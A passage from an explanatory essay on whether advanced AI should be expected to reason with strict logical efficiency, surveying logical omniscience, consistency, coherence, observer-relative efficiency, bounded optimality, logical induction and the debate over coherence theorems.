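# Should we expect advanced AI to be strictly logical? Ideal rationality and the reasoning errors of language models

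## What would it mean for an advanced AI to be strictly logical?

Strict logical efficiency is the expectation that an AI system will reason and choose without avoidable error. Philosophers and economists have long used imaginary agents who draw every valid inference and always choose the option that best serves their aims, and some arguments about future AI use the same idea. According to these arguments, nobody should predict the behaviour of a machine far more capable than any person by assuming that it will overlook something a person can see. Today's AI systems match this ideal poorly, because they get simple riddles wrong even though they solve hard mathematics problems and write working software.

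Most of these systems run on language models, which Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes as neural networks that learn to mimic human language. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning models became mainstream after January 2025 and do better with more computing time. It also reports that one of them, s1, improved substantially on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it could spend longer on each response. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an AI agent works with little or no human oversight. It makes plans to achieve goals, works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating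 to other agents. The same glossary distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, so a system can have abilities that its language model lacks.

In decision theory, the expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees her 5. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The theory describes how people ought to choose, and in many real situations it predicts their actual choices poorly. Anyone who expects an advanced AI to maximise expected utility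 is using the theory to predict the choices of a kind of agent that nobody has yet observed.

### The argument from puzzles

The case against expecting strict logic from advanced AI often starts from the riddles. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Language models fail logic puzzles that people find easy.
2. Developers will build advanced AI from such models.
3. So nobody should expect advanced AI to be strictly logical.

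There is good evidence for the first premise. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated easy problems in counting, first-order logic, proof trees and travel planning, and found that the leading models of the time frequently failed them. Even the people most afraid of superhuman AI accept the point. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions the old riddle about a surgeon who turns out to be the patient's mother. When someone rewrites the riddle so that the plain answer is correct, language models tend to give the trick answer anyway.

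The Tower of Hanoi is a game in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found that a Claude model solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as a sign that models of that type were very unlikely to reach artificial general intelligence. He conceded that plenty of people also fail with eight discs, but argued that computers were invented precisely to be reliable where people are not.

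Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* sets out the opposing view. Arbital is a reference site on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The view is roughly that an AI with enough cognitive power will make no mistake that a human can foresee, because the AI can use the same reasoning that reveals the mistake to the human. Someone who holds this view can accept every example of a model failing a riddle and attribute the failures to the weakness of those systems.

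The two sides may mean different things by "strictly logical", so they may not disagree as directly as they seem to. The phrase has at least four meanings: logical omniscience, consistency, coherence, and efficiency relative to an observer.

### Omniscience and consistency

A logically omniscient agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes. The idea comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, where it was an unwelcome result. Epistemic logicians usually say that a person knows something if it is true in every possible situation compatible with her information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses the example of Zoe, who hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. Every situation compatible with what Zoe hears includes a hen, but only some include a dog, so she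 knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

The statement "there is a hen or a dog in the yard" is true in all of the situations Zoe considers possible, so by the definition she knows it too. She also knows every other consequence of the hen's presence, however remote, and every theorem of the logic. Omniscience in this sense doesn't require knowing all the facts, since Zoe still doesn't know whether there is a dog in the yard, but it is far more than we can expect of a reasoner with finite time and memory.

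Consistency is a weaker demand: an agent must not hold beliefs, or give answers, that contradict one another. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded much of the field, described someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory but cannot state its distant consequences. He refused to call such a person inconsistent. She believes the axioms, she has no opinion on some theorem that follows from them, and nothing in her head clashes with anything else. She passes the test of consistency and fails the test of omniscience. (If she went on to deny the theorem, she would hold an inconsistent set of beliefs without being able to see it.)

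Language models can fail in a much less excusable way than missing a distant theorem. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, repeats a case in which Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. Newer models are better, but *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared a model's answers across rewordings of the same logical problem, concluded that high accuracy does not guarantee stable answers. On stacked negations ("it is not the case that X is not Y"), the consistency of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was only 50% when it answered without worked examples. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, giving the same wrong answer to every rewording.

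### Coherence

Coherence extends this requirement from beliefs to degrees of belief and preferences. A coherent agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, and its preferences obey the rules of expected utility theory. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and the chance of no rain at 0.5 is incoherent. So is someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no numbers assigned to the three options could match all three preferences. Decision theorists point out that a trader could exploit such a person as a "money pump".

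Expected utility also depends on how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. If the values in the umbrella example were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry with free hands, the ranking of outcomes would be the same as before. But taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4, and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should now leave it. The theory places no limit on what an agent may value, so an agent that cares only about paperclips can be as coherent as one that cares about its neighbours.

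Taken literally, coherence still requires logical omniscience, because the standard rules of probability assign a probability of 1 to every logical truth and a fully coherent agent would have to recognise all of them. Philosophers also dispute whether the rules of coherence describe all rational preferences. A companion entry in the encyclopedia, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), names four challenges: infinite values, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. An AI that departed from expected utility theory on one of these points might not be making a mistake.

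Researchers also use "incoherence" in a quite different sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to go wrong in one particular direction, and variance, the tendency to scatter between answers. Total error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance. If a model's total error is 0.20 and variance contributes 0.15, its error-incoherence is 0.75. This measure doesn't show whether the model's preferences are circular. A model might reproduce the same circular preferences on every attempt, which would make it incoherent in the decision theorist's sense even though its answers didn't vary.

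### Efficiency relative to an observer

Efficiency compares an agent with a person looking for its mistakes, whereas the standards so far compare it with a set of rules. Arbital defines an agent as efficient relative to a person, within some domain, if it makes no real error there that the person could systematically predict. For beliefs, epistemic efficiency means that the person cannot predict in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong. For choices, instrumental efficiency means that the agent's strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the person can think of within the domain.

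Arbital's first example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence need not know the exact number, and its estimate may be well off. But an observer should not expect to have a good reason, beforehand, to think the estimate will be 10% too high, because the AI could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate. An efficient agent can therefore be badly wrong, as long as the observer could not have predicted the direction of the error.

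Share prices are the closest everyday example of estimates whose errors are hard to predict. The prices of heavily traded companies often turn out to be wrong, sometimes by a lot, yet anyone who claims a repeatable method for predicting 10% moves in large American shares over a month is almost certainly mistaken. The comparison applies only to beliefs. Markets estimate what companies are worth, but nobody can pay a market to design a nuclear power plant and trust that no engineer could propose a better design.

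Arbital's example for choices is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow strategy X, and a critic thinks of a strategy Y that should yield more paperclips. The critic can conclude that the AI will probably not follow X, but not that it will follow Y, since it may have found a strategy better than both. If it does follow X, then either Y had a flaw she missed or X would yield more paperclips than she thought. We can therefore use efficiency to reject predictions that depend on the AI missing something obvious, but not to predict what it will do.

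The last example shows why efficiency is always relative to someone. An ordinary player who sees a modern chess program make a bizarre move should assume that the move is strong, or that the one she expected was weak. A grandmaster with hours to study the position is better placed to judge the move. According to Arbital, chess programs are far stronger than any human but have not reached the point where every apparent blunder must be a strong move. *relative ability*, a page on the forum LessWrong that ranks levels of machine skill, rates them more highly and dates the point at which human advice stopped improving a chess program's play to around 2016. On either account, the program was efficient relative to the ordinary player. But it was never logically omniscient. The rules of chess settle, by logic alone, whether White can force a win from the opening position, and no program has worked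 out the answer.

Efficiency depends on the domain as well as the observer. An unbeatable chess program has no special ability to predict tomorrow's weather. Even within one domain, great strength does not guarantee efficiency. *Relative ability* notes that a program may play well enough to shock the best human players and still have odd weaknesses that they can recognise. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement recounts how researchers beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with a predictable series of moves that led it to blunder where amateurs would not. KataGo was not efficient relative to anyone who had learned the trick, because they could foresee its error.

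Instrumental efficiency measures a strategy against the agent's own preferences, so those preferences must be definite enough to measure against. A chess program plainly aims to win, but with other software, someone has to define the goals first. A reader commenting on the Arbital page wondered whether any reasonable definition of Google Maps' goals would make it efficient, and thought that none would. If a language model's goals shift with the wording of a request, it is unclear which goals to measure it against. A model therefore needs some degree of coherence before we can ask whether it is instrumentally efficient.

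Another commenter questioned whether the concept was needed, saying that few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency and that the safety problem does not change in kind when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. The reply defended efficiency as plausible given enough cognitive power, but admitted that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly says that efficiency relative to human civilisation is sufficient, but not necessary, for an AI to be able to use any tactic a human can think of. A machine with a few foreseeable blind spots might still find most of those tactics.

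### Where the premises apply

The first premise of the puzzle argument, that language models fail easy puzzles, counts against omniscience because a model that fails has not drawn a consequence of the information in the puzzle. The premise also counts against consistency when a model contradicts itself. It has little bearing on the coherence of preferences, which logic puzzles do not normally test. Whether a failure counts against efficiency depends on its details. The surgeon riddle is a clear violation, since anyone who knows the model's habit can predict its wrong answer. Random slips are harder to classify. An observer may be unable to predict them, but if she can solve the puzzle every time and the model is trying to solve it, her strategy is still better than the model's. In both cases, the failure shows inefficiency only on puzzles, and only relative to people who can solve them.

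The second premise, that developers will build advanced AI from such models, is the same under all four readings. It supports the conclusion that advanced AI will share a defect of today's models only if that defect survives further training and whatever components developers add. Marcus himself allows that a language model can sometimes, though not reliably, write a program to make up for its own weakness. Advanced AI will certainly fall short of omniscience, because every finite system does. It is an open empirical question whether inconsistency and incoherence will also persist, and the two camps' disagreement is over whether humanly predictable errors will.

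The conclusion is therefore easy to establish without the puzzles if "strictly logical" means omniscient. But the reply about the paperclip maximiser assumes only that, in the domain under discussion, the AI will not miss an option that the person making the prediction can see. The puzzles would refute this reply only if they showed that advanced systems will keep making foreseeable mistakes in planning and strategy, and a failed riddle is at best indirect evidence of that. Mitchell's essay gives one reason for caution, which is that skill at one kind of task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but often does not in current AI.

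## Could any reasoner be strictly logical?

Logical omniscience entered philosophy as a by-product of how epistemic logic defines knowledge. Under this definition, a person knows every logical consequence of what she knows, without needing any time or effort to work it out. Héctor-Neri Castañeda reviewed Hintikka's book mostly favourably in 1964 but complained that its notions of knowledge and belief were much too strong.

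*Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) connects the problem with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates suggests that we learn nothing from deduction. If a conclusion is already implicit in the premises, it is hard to explain what a mathematician gains by proving it.

Hintikka responded by reinterpreting the word "know". On his reading, "she knows that A" means roughly that A follows from what she knows, so she could not defend a denial of it. The theory is then not false of people, because it describes only what they could work out in principle. But it no longer describes what anybody has actually worked out, and we need to know that to predict how a person or a machine will behave.

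Probability theory requires the same omniscience of a coherent agent. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, noted the odd consequence that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit to obey the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Mathematics alone fixes the digits of pi, so a coherent agent must give the correct digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. Such an agent can learn by observing the world, but it never has a reason to think a problem through.

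### What deduction costs

Some of the limits on real reasoners would apply to a computer of any size. Mathematicians usually state their theories in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement in this logic, whether it is valid. A program that generates proofs one after another will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and the program has no general way to detect this. So a reasoner with unlimited time could reach any particular consequence of its beliefs, but it could not always confirm that those beliefs were consistent.

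Propositional logic is simpler. It joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", and a truth table can answer any question about it. Each row of the table gives one way for the basic statements to be true or false. Three independent statements need 8 rows, ten need 1,024, and n need 2ⁿ. A reasoner can check whether a set of beliefs is consistent by looking for a row in which all of them are true.

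The philosopher Cherniak (1983) criticised his colleagues for idealising the memory of the agents they wrote about, and proposed a theory of minimal rather than ideal rationality. In his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he calculated how large a truth table an imaginary supercomputer could check. The machine checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and runs for 20 billion years, which was then an estimate of the age of the universe. Cherniak claimed that it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions.

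Light crosses a proton, which is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres wide, in about 5.7 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the machine could check roughly 1.1 × 10⁴¹ rows in that time. The table for 138 propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and would take about 63 billion years. Cherniak was right, and even 137 propositions would be too many. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, as currently estimated, the limit falls from 136 propositions to 135. A machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more.

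This calculation rules out only truth tables, which are close to the worst way to check consistency. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check formulas with many thousands of variables. This works because practical problems usually have a structure that lets the program skip most of the rows. Some restricted kinds of belief are always easy to check. For example, if all of an agent's beliefs are simple facts or rules of the form "if p and q, then r", a computer can check them in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.

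The general problem is much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that checking a set of propositional beliefs for consistency is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be verified quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all cases of such a problem in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The claim that no physical reasoner can keep a large and varied set of beliefs consistent therefore depends on a very well supported conjecture.

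Even this conjecture is about the worst cases, and the difficulty of a particular case can depend on how the reasoner approaches it. Eleven pigeons cannot fit into ten holes unless at least two share. The same is true for any number of holes when there is one more pigeon than holes, and each case can be written in propositional logic as a tautology, a statement true by its form alone. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that proofs of these tautologies by resolution, the method behind many automated theorem provers, grow exponentially with the number of holes. Two years later Samuel Buss showed that an ordinary textbook system of axioms and rules has proofs of manageable length. With many holes, a reasoner that used only resolution would need too many steps to prove something a child can see, even though every step was valid.

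The way a question is worded also affects whether a person can answer it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gives the example of asking someone whether 43 × 37 is 1,591. She can notice that the product is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1,600 − 9, and say yes. Asked instead for the prime factors of 1,591, she will probably be stuck, although the answer contains the same information. It is hard to say whether she "knows" the factors, and better to say that she has a quick procedure for multiplying but not for factoring.

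We also avoid omniscience if we think of knowledge as a stock of procedures. In 1965 Alan Cobham showed that combining a few basic operations on numbers in certain ways gives exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An agent could combine its quick procedures in all of these ways and still be unable to calculate most functions, whereas an agent that combined its beliefs in every way that logic allows would be omniscient.

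### Reasoning from inside the world

A machine with enormous computing power would face a further difficulty if it had to reason about a world that contained it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes an imaginary video game player, Alexei, who can hold the entire game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in each possible game, so he is never uncertain about logic. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, resembles Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

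The other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Because she is smaller than that world, she cannot store even one complete and accurate description of it. She also has to think about herself as part of it, which can lead her to make bad choices even if her logic is flawless.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the danger with a program that has access to its own source code and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The program searches for a proof of what it would get from each choice and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. If it finds no proof, it takes the ten. Consider the statement "if the program takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". If the program found a proof of this, it would take the five. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would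 not take the ten, and standard logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The program can therefore show that if the statement is provable, it is true. According to Löb's theorem (1955), any statement with this property is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.

The program has made no logical mistake, but it chooses using "if" statements about actions it will not take, and logic does not usefully constrain those statements. So even an agent that could prove everything provable would need a sound way to think about the options it rejects.

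### Is it always rational to be consistent?

No finite agent can find every contradiction among its beliefs, and the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, suggests that even a rational agent might keep some that it notices. A historian writes a book containing 100 claims. She has checked each one carefully and believes it. In the preface she apologises for the errors that must remain, because she knows that books like hers always contain some. She can see that her 100 claims and her belief that the book contains errors cannot all be true.

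Suppose she is 99% sure of each claim and the claims are independent. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability of at least one error is about 0.63, so she is right to apologise. She could restore consistency by withdrawing the apology, but then she would be claiming something that is probably false. She could instead withdraw some of the claims, but she would have to remove 32 before everything left in the book was more likely than not to be true, and on average fewer than one of those 32 would be false.

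Some philosophers hold that the historian should regard each of her claims as very probable rather than believe it outright. They can point out that in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so nobody can safely reason from inconsistent beliefs. Others reply that the danger arises only if she combines all 100 claims and reasons from the result, and she has good reason not to do that because she gives the combination a probability of only 37%.

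Both sides can accept her probabilities, which are coherent, so an agent's yes-or-no answers can be inconsistent even when the degrees of belief behind them are not. The paradox depends on many small risks adding up, so it does not excuse a model that answers "true" both to a statement and to its denial. Those two probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot both be high.

Coherence has a similar complication, because an agent's probabilities can change as it thinks. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives an example based on the rule that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Let A be a theorem that the agent has not yet proved, and let B be a lemma, a smaller result that would be very helpful in proving A. If we ask how probable A is, the agent might say 0.3. If we then ask about "A and B", the agent notices the lemma, sees how a proof of A might go,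 and says 0.5. It has now given "A and B" a higher probability than it gave A, even though it received no new evidence about the outside world.

This resembles the conjunction fallacy, but Arbital's agent never considers "A and B" more likely than A at any one moment. In the example that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous, many people with both options in front of them judged it more likely that a woman called Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The agent's answers are inconsistent only if we compare ones from different times, and the later answer is better because of the thinking in between. If we asked about A again after the agent had thought of the lemma, it would say at least 0.5. An agent could avoid the mismatch entirely only by thinking of every useful lemma before it gave its first answer.

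Arbital concludes that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and computing power. The page says it is quite plausible that an advanced agent would strictly obey some bounded version of the rules, but acknowledges a large gap in our understanding of what those rules would be.

### Standards that a finite agent could meet

Logicians first tried to fill this gap by repairing epistemic logic. One repair adds "impossible worlds", situations in which the laws of logic fail, so that a person can consider it possible that a theorem is false. Another says that a person explicitly knows something only if she is also aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such techniques make it harder to explain the inferences that people do make reliably. Someone who knows that it is cold and wet normally knows that it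 is cold, but a theory that lets her miss any consequence of what she knows has to add this inference separately.

Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets tie knowledge to evidence instead. Their logics contain statements of the form "she knows A on the basis of evidence t". Whenever such a statement is derivable, a computer can find a proof of A in time polynomial in the combined size of A and t. If a theorem has only enormous proofs, the evidence for it must be enormous too, so a reasoner does not automatically know the remote consequences of what she knows.

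On Cherniak's account of rationality, a minimally rational agent has to make some of the valid inferences from its beliefs but need not make all of them, and it may use rules of thumb that are sometimes wrong if they serve it well in its circumstances. This fits people much better than omniscience does. But "some" is vague, and the theory leaves open which inferences an agent could miss and still count as rational. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, argues against Cherniak that certain logical abilities are common to all rational creatures. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, asks which consequences an agent can reach, and develops a framework that models how much computation each inference takes as the agent works through a task using its chosen strategy.

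Computer scientists have tended to ask which program is best for a given machine. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian fix a machine, a class of environments and a measure of success. They call a program bounded optimal if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected score in those environments. The score already reflects any loss caused by the time spent calculating.

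Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose that letters arrive once a second and that any letter the machine has no time to read goes into the wrong bin. A careful program takes four seconds to read an address and is right 99% of the time, while a quick program takes one second and is right 90% of the time. The careful program has time to read only a quarter of the letters, so it sorts about 25% of all the letters correctly, compared with 90% for the quick program. On a machine four times as fast, the careful program has time to read every letter and sorts 99% correctly, so it becomes the better choice.

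A finite agent can meet the standard of bounded optimality, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory can run only a finite number of programs and at least one of them must be the best. A bounded-optimal program can still make mistakes that look avoidable. It may get an easy puzzle wrong if such puzzles rarely come up and the code to solve them would slow down everything else. On those puzzles, the program would not be efficient relative to an observer who knew about the gap. Finding the best program can also be far harder than running it, and Russell and Subramanian leave that work to the designer. They also offer a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if running on a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match the best program on all sufficiently hard problems.

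Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, a method that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, a researcher identifies the problem the mind is solving, proposes a set of mental operations and the time and effort each one takes, and works out which strategy uses them best. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Lieder, Griffiths and others used the method to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they think of. If people reach an estimate by making small adjustments to that number, and each adjustment takes time but improves the estimate less than the one before, the best strategy is to stop early and accept some bias.

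This method can make almost any behaviour look rational, because a researcher who chooses the costs after seeing the data can usually find some that fit. The explanation is convincing only if she measures the costs independently or uses them to predict something new, such as how much the bias will shrink when people have more time.

### Logical induction

None of these standards specifies how confident an agent should be in a mathematical claim it has neither proved nor refuted. *Embedded Agency* lists this problem, called logical uncertainty, as an open problem. The most developed answer comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, which treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market.

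Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the agent's probability for the statement. Each day the agent publishes new prices, and a separate process adds newly proved theorems to a growing list. Traders, which are programs that compute their orders in polynomial time, buy and sell at the published prices. We value a trader's holdings each day under every combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not obviously ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but can rise without limit. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit the market.

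Suppose, for example, that the agent must give the probability that a distant digit of pi is a 7, long before anyone could calculate it. It then faces an endless series of such questions about ever more distant digits. If it keeps saying 0.15, a trader can sell it a share each time for 15 cents. As far as anyone can tell, about one in ten of these digits will be a 7, so the trader will pay out about 10 cents a share on average and keep 5. After 1,000 questions the trader will be roughly $50 ahead, and its profit will keep growing. An agent that satisfies the criterion must therefore end up with prices close to 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits better. A probability of 0.1 is sensible for someone who cannot do the calculation, but standard probability theory would accept only 0 or 1.

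Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm and proved that it meets the criterion. Each day the algorithm adds another trader to its list, limits how much each trader can lose, and looks for prices at which all of them together can make almost no profit. They also proved that these prices, which serve as the agent's probabilities, become fully coherent in the long run, with every provable statement approaching 1 and every refutable statement approaching 0. They proved too that if a fast program produces an endless series of theorems, the agent eventually learns the pattern and gives each new theorem a high probability soon after the program produces it, even if the proof is so long that the agent will not see it until much later.

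All of these guarantees are about the long run. On any particular day, the agent may give a probability of 0.9 to both a statement and its denial, and it may have done so every day until then. No finite run of such mistakes violates the criterion, because traders can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad prices. No program can calculate, for every statement, how long its price will take to settle, because we could use that program to decide which statements are provable, which Church and Turing showed is impossible. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction shows that a computable agent can approach coherence without ever being omniscient, but it gives us no reason to expect coherent answers from a given machine on a given day.

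Some researchers doubt that logic should play this role at all. They argue that an agent ultimately needs its actions to turn out well, and that a good score on mathematical bets is at best indirect evidence that they will. They would rather judge an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward a better-informed agent would have got. Defenders of logical induction reply that an agent can learn a great deal from imaginary problems. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can prepare for her first real game by thinking through imaginary positions.

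In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer include action in their definition of rationality. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and has a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. To be rational, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, and may go on rejecting that hypothesis only if the tests show that the rewards fall short of the predictions. The agent does not need to be logically omniscient, because it can judge a hypothesis by the rewards from following its recommendations.

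Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a sure 5 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some distant digit of pi is a 7. It will learn to take the bet, which is worth about 10 cents, and if the sure payment rises to 15 cents, it will learn to take that instead. The theory also handles the choice between the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, provided the agent faces it many times. If the agent keeps taking the five, a hypothesis that predicts $10 for taking the ten will keep predicting more than the agent expects to get. The agent must therefore test the hypothesis by taking the ten, and it will find that the prediction is correct.

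Testing is also the theory's main weakness. An agent that tries every promising hypothesis will sometimes try a terrible one, and because the theory uses only long-run averages, a disaster on the tenth decision does not count against the agent. This is acceptable if each loss is small and does not affect the next decision, but much less so if one bad choice can ruin everything after it or if the agent makes an important decision only once.

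## Do rationality theorems show that an advanced AI must be coherent?

No finite agent can be perfectly coherent, but many people who write about the risks of AI still expect advanced systems to come close. They reason that incoherent agents lose things they value, and that capable agents will stop doing so. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky later developed it. It runs:

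1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Advanced agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent advanced agents as maximising expected utility, which means that they will be coherent.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. To represent an agent as maximising expected utility, we only need to find probabilities and utilities that fit its choices. The agent itself need not calculate any of these.

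### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit expected utility theory. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

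- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it in exchange for something better.
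- Independence: adding the same chance of a third option to both sides never reverses a preference. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

If an agent obeys all four, we can work out its utilities from its choices between gambles. With the original umbrella utilities of 0, 5 and 10, for example, the walker is indifferent between a guarantee of being dry but encumbered and a fair coin toss between getting wet and being dry with free hands.

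The theorem does not mention losses of money or anything else. To support the first premise, we need separate arguments that an agent loses something by breaking the axioms.

### Taxis, switches and bets

Arbital uses the example of a traveller to show how circular preferences can cost money. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi each time she can move to a city she prefers. Starting in Berkeley, she takes three taxis and arrives back in Berkeley $150 poorer. Her strategy was dominated, because staying in Berkeley would have left her in the same place with more money.

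Arbital's other example is a simplified version of the Allais paradox, in which people's choices break the independence axiom. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most people also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices. If $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility *u*, the first choice requires 0.9*u* to be less than 1. The second requires 0.09*u* to be greater than 0.1, so 0.9*u* must be greater than 1.

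Suppose a woman with these preferences is about to play 2A or 2B, depending on the position of a switch. Two ten-sided dice will give a number from 00 to 99. 2A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and 2B pays $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch is set to A, and she pays a cent to move it to B. The first die comes up 9. She now faces the choice between 1A and 1B, because A will certainly pay $1 million and B has a 90% chance of paying $5 million. So she pays another cent to move the switch back to A, where it started. If the first die had shown anything else, she would have won nothing with either setting and lost one cent, so she would have done better to leave the switch alone whatever the dice showed.

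A Dutch book is a similar trap for incoherent beliefs. The person from earlier who puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and of no rain at 0.5 thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If her two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could make a certain profit by buying the tickets from her instead.

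Arbital holds that no other theory of decision has comparable support from so many different arguments of this type. But some of these traps work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. A traveller who foresees the whole circuit can refuse the first taxi. If the gambler knows she may want to switch back, she can keep her first cent, or pay it and resolve not to pay the second. Decision theorists have responded with more elaborate sequences of offers meant to catch agents who plan. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 work the most extensive treatment. Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue for completeness and then relies on completeness in arguing for the other three axioms, so his case for all four depends on the first argument.

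### Are there any coherence theorems?

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that establish the first premise. Writers on AI had cited several well-known results as if they did. Leonard Savage's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem show only that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will act as if it maximised expected utility. Neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to establishing the premise. It shows, roughly, that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

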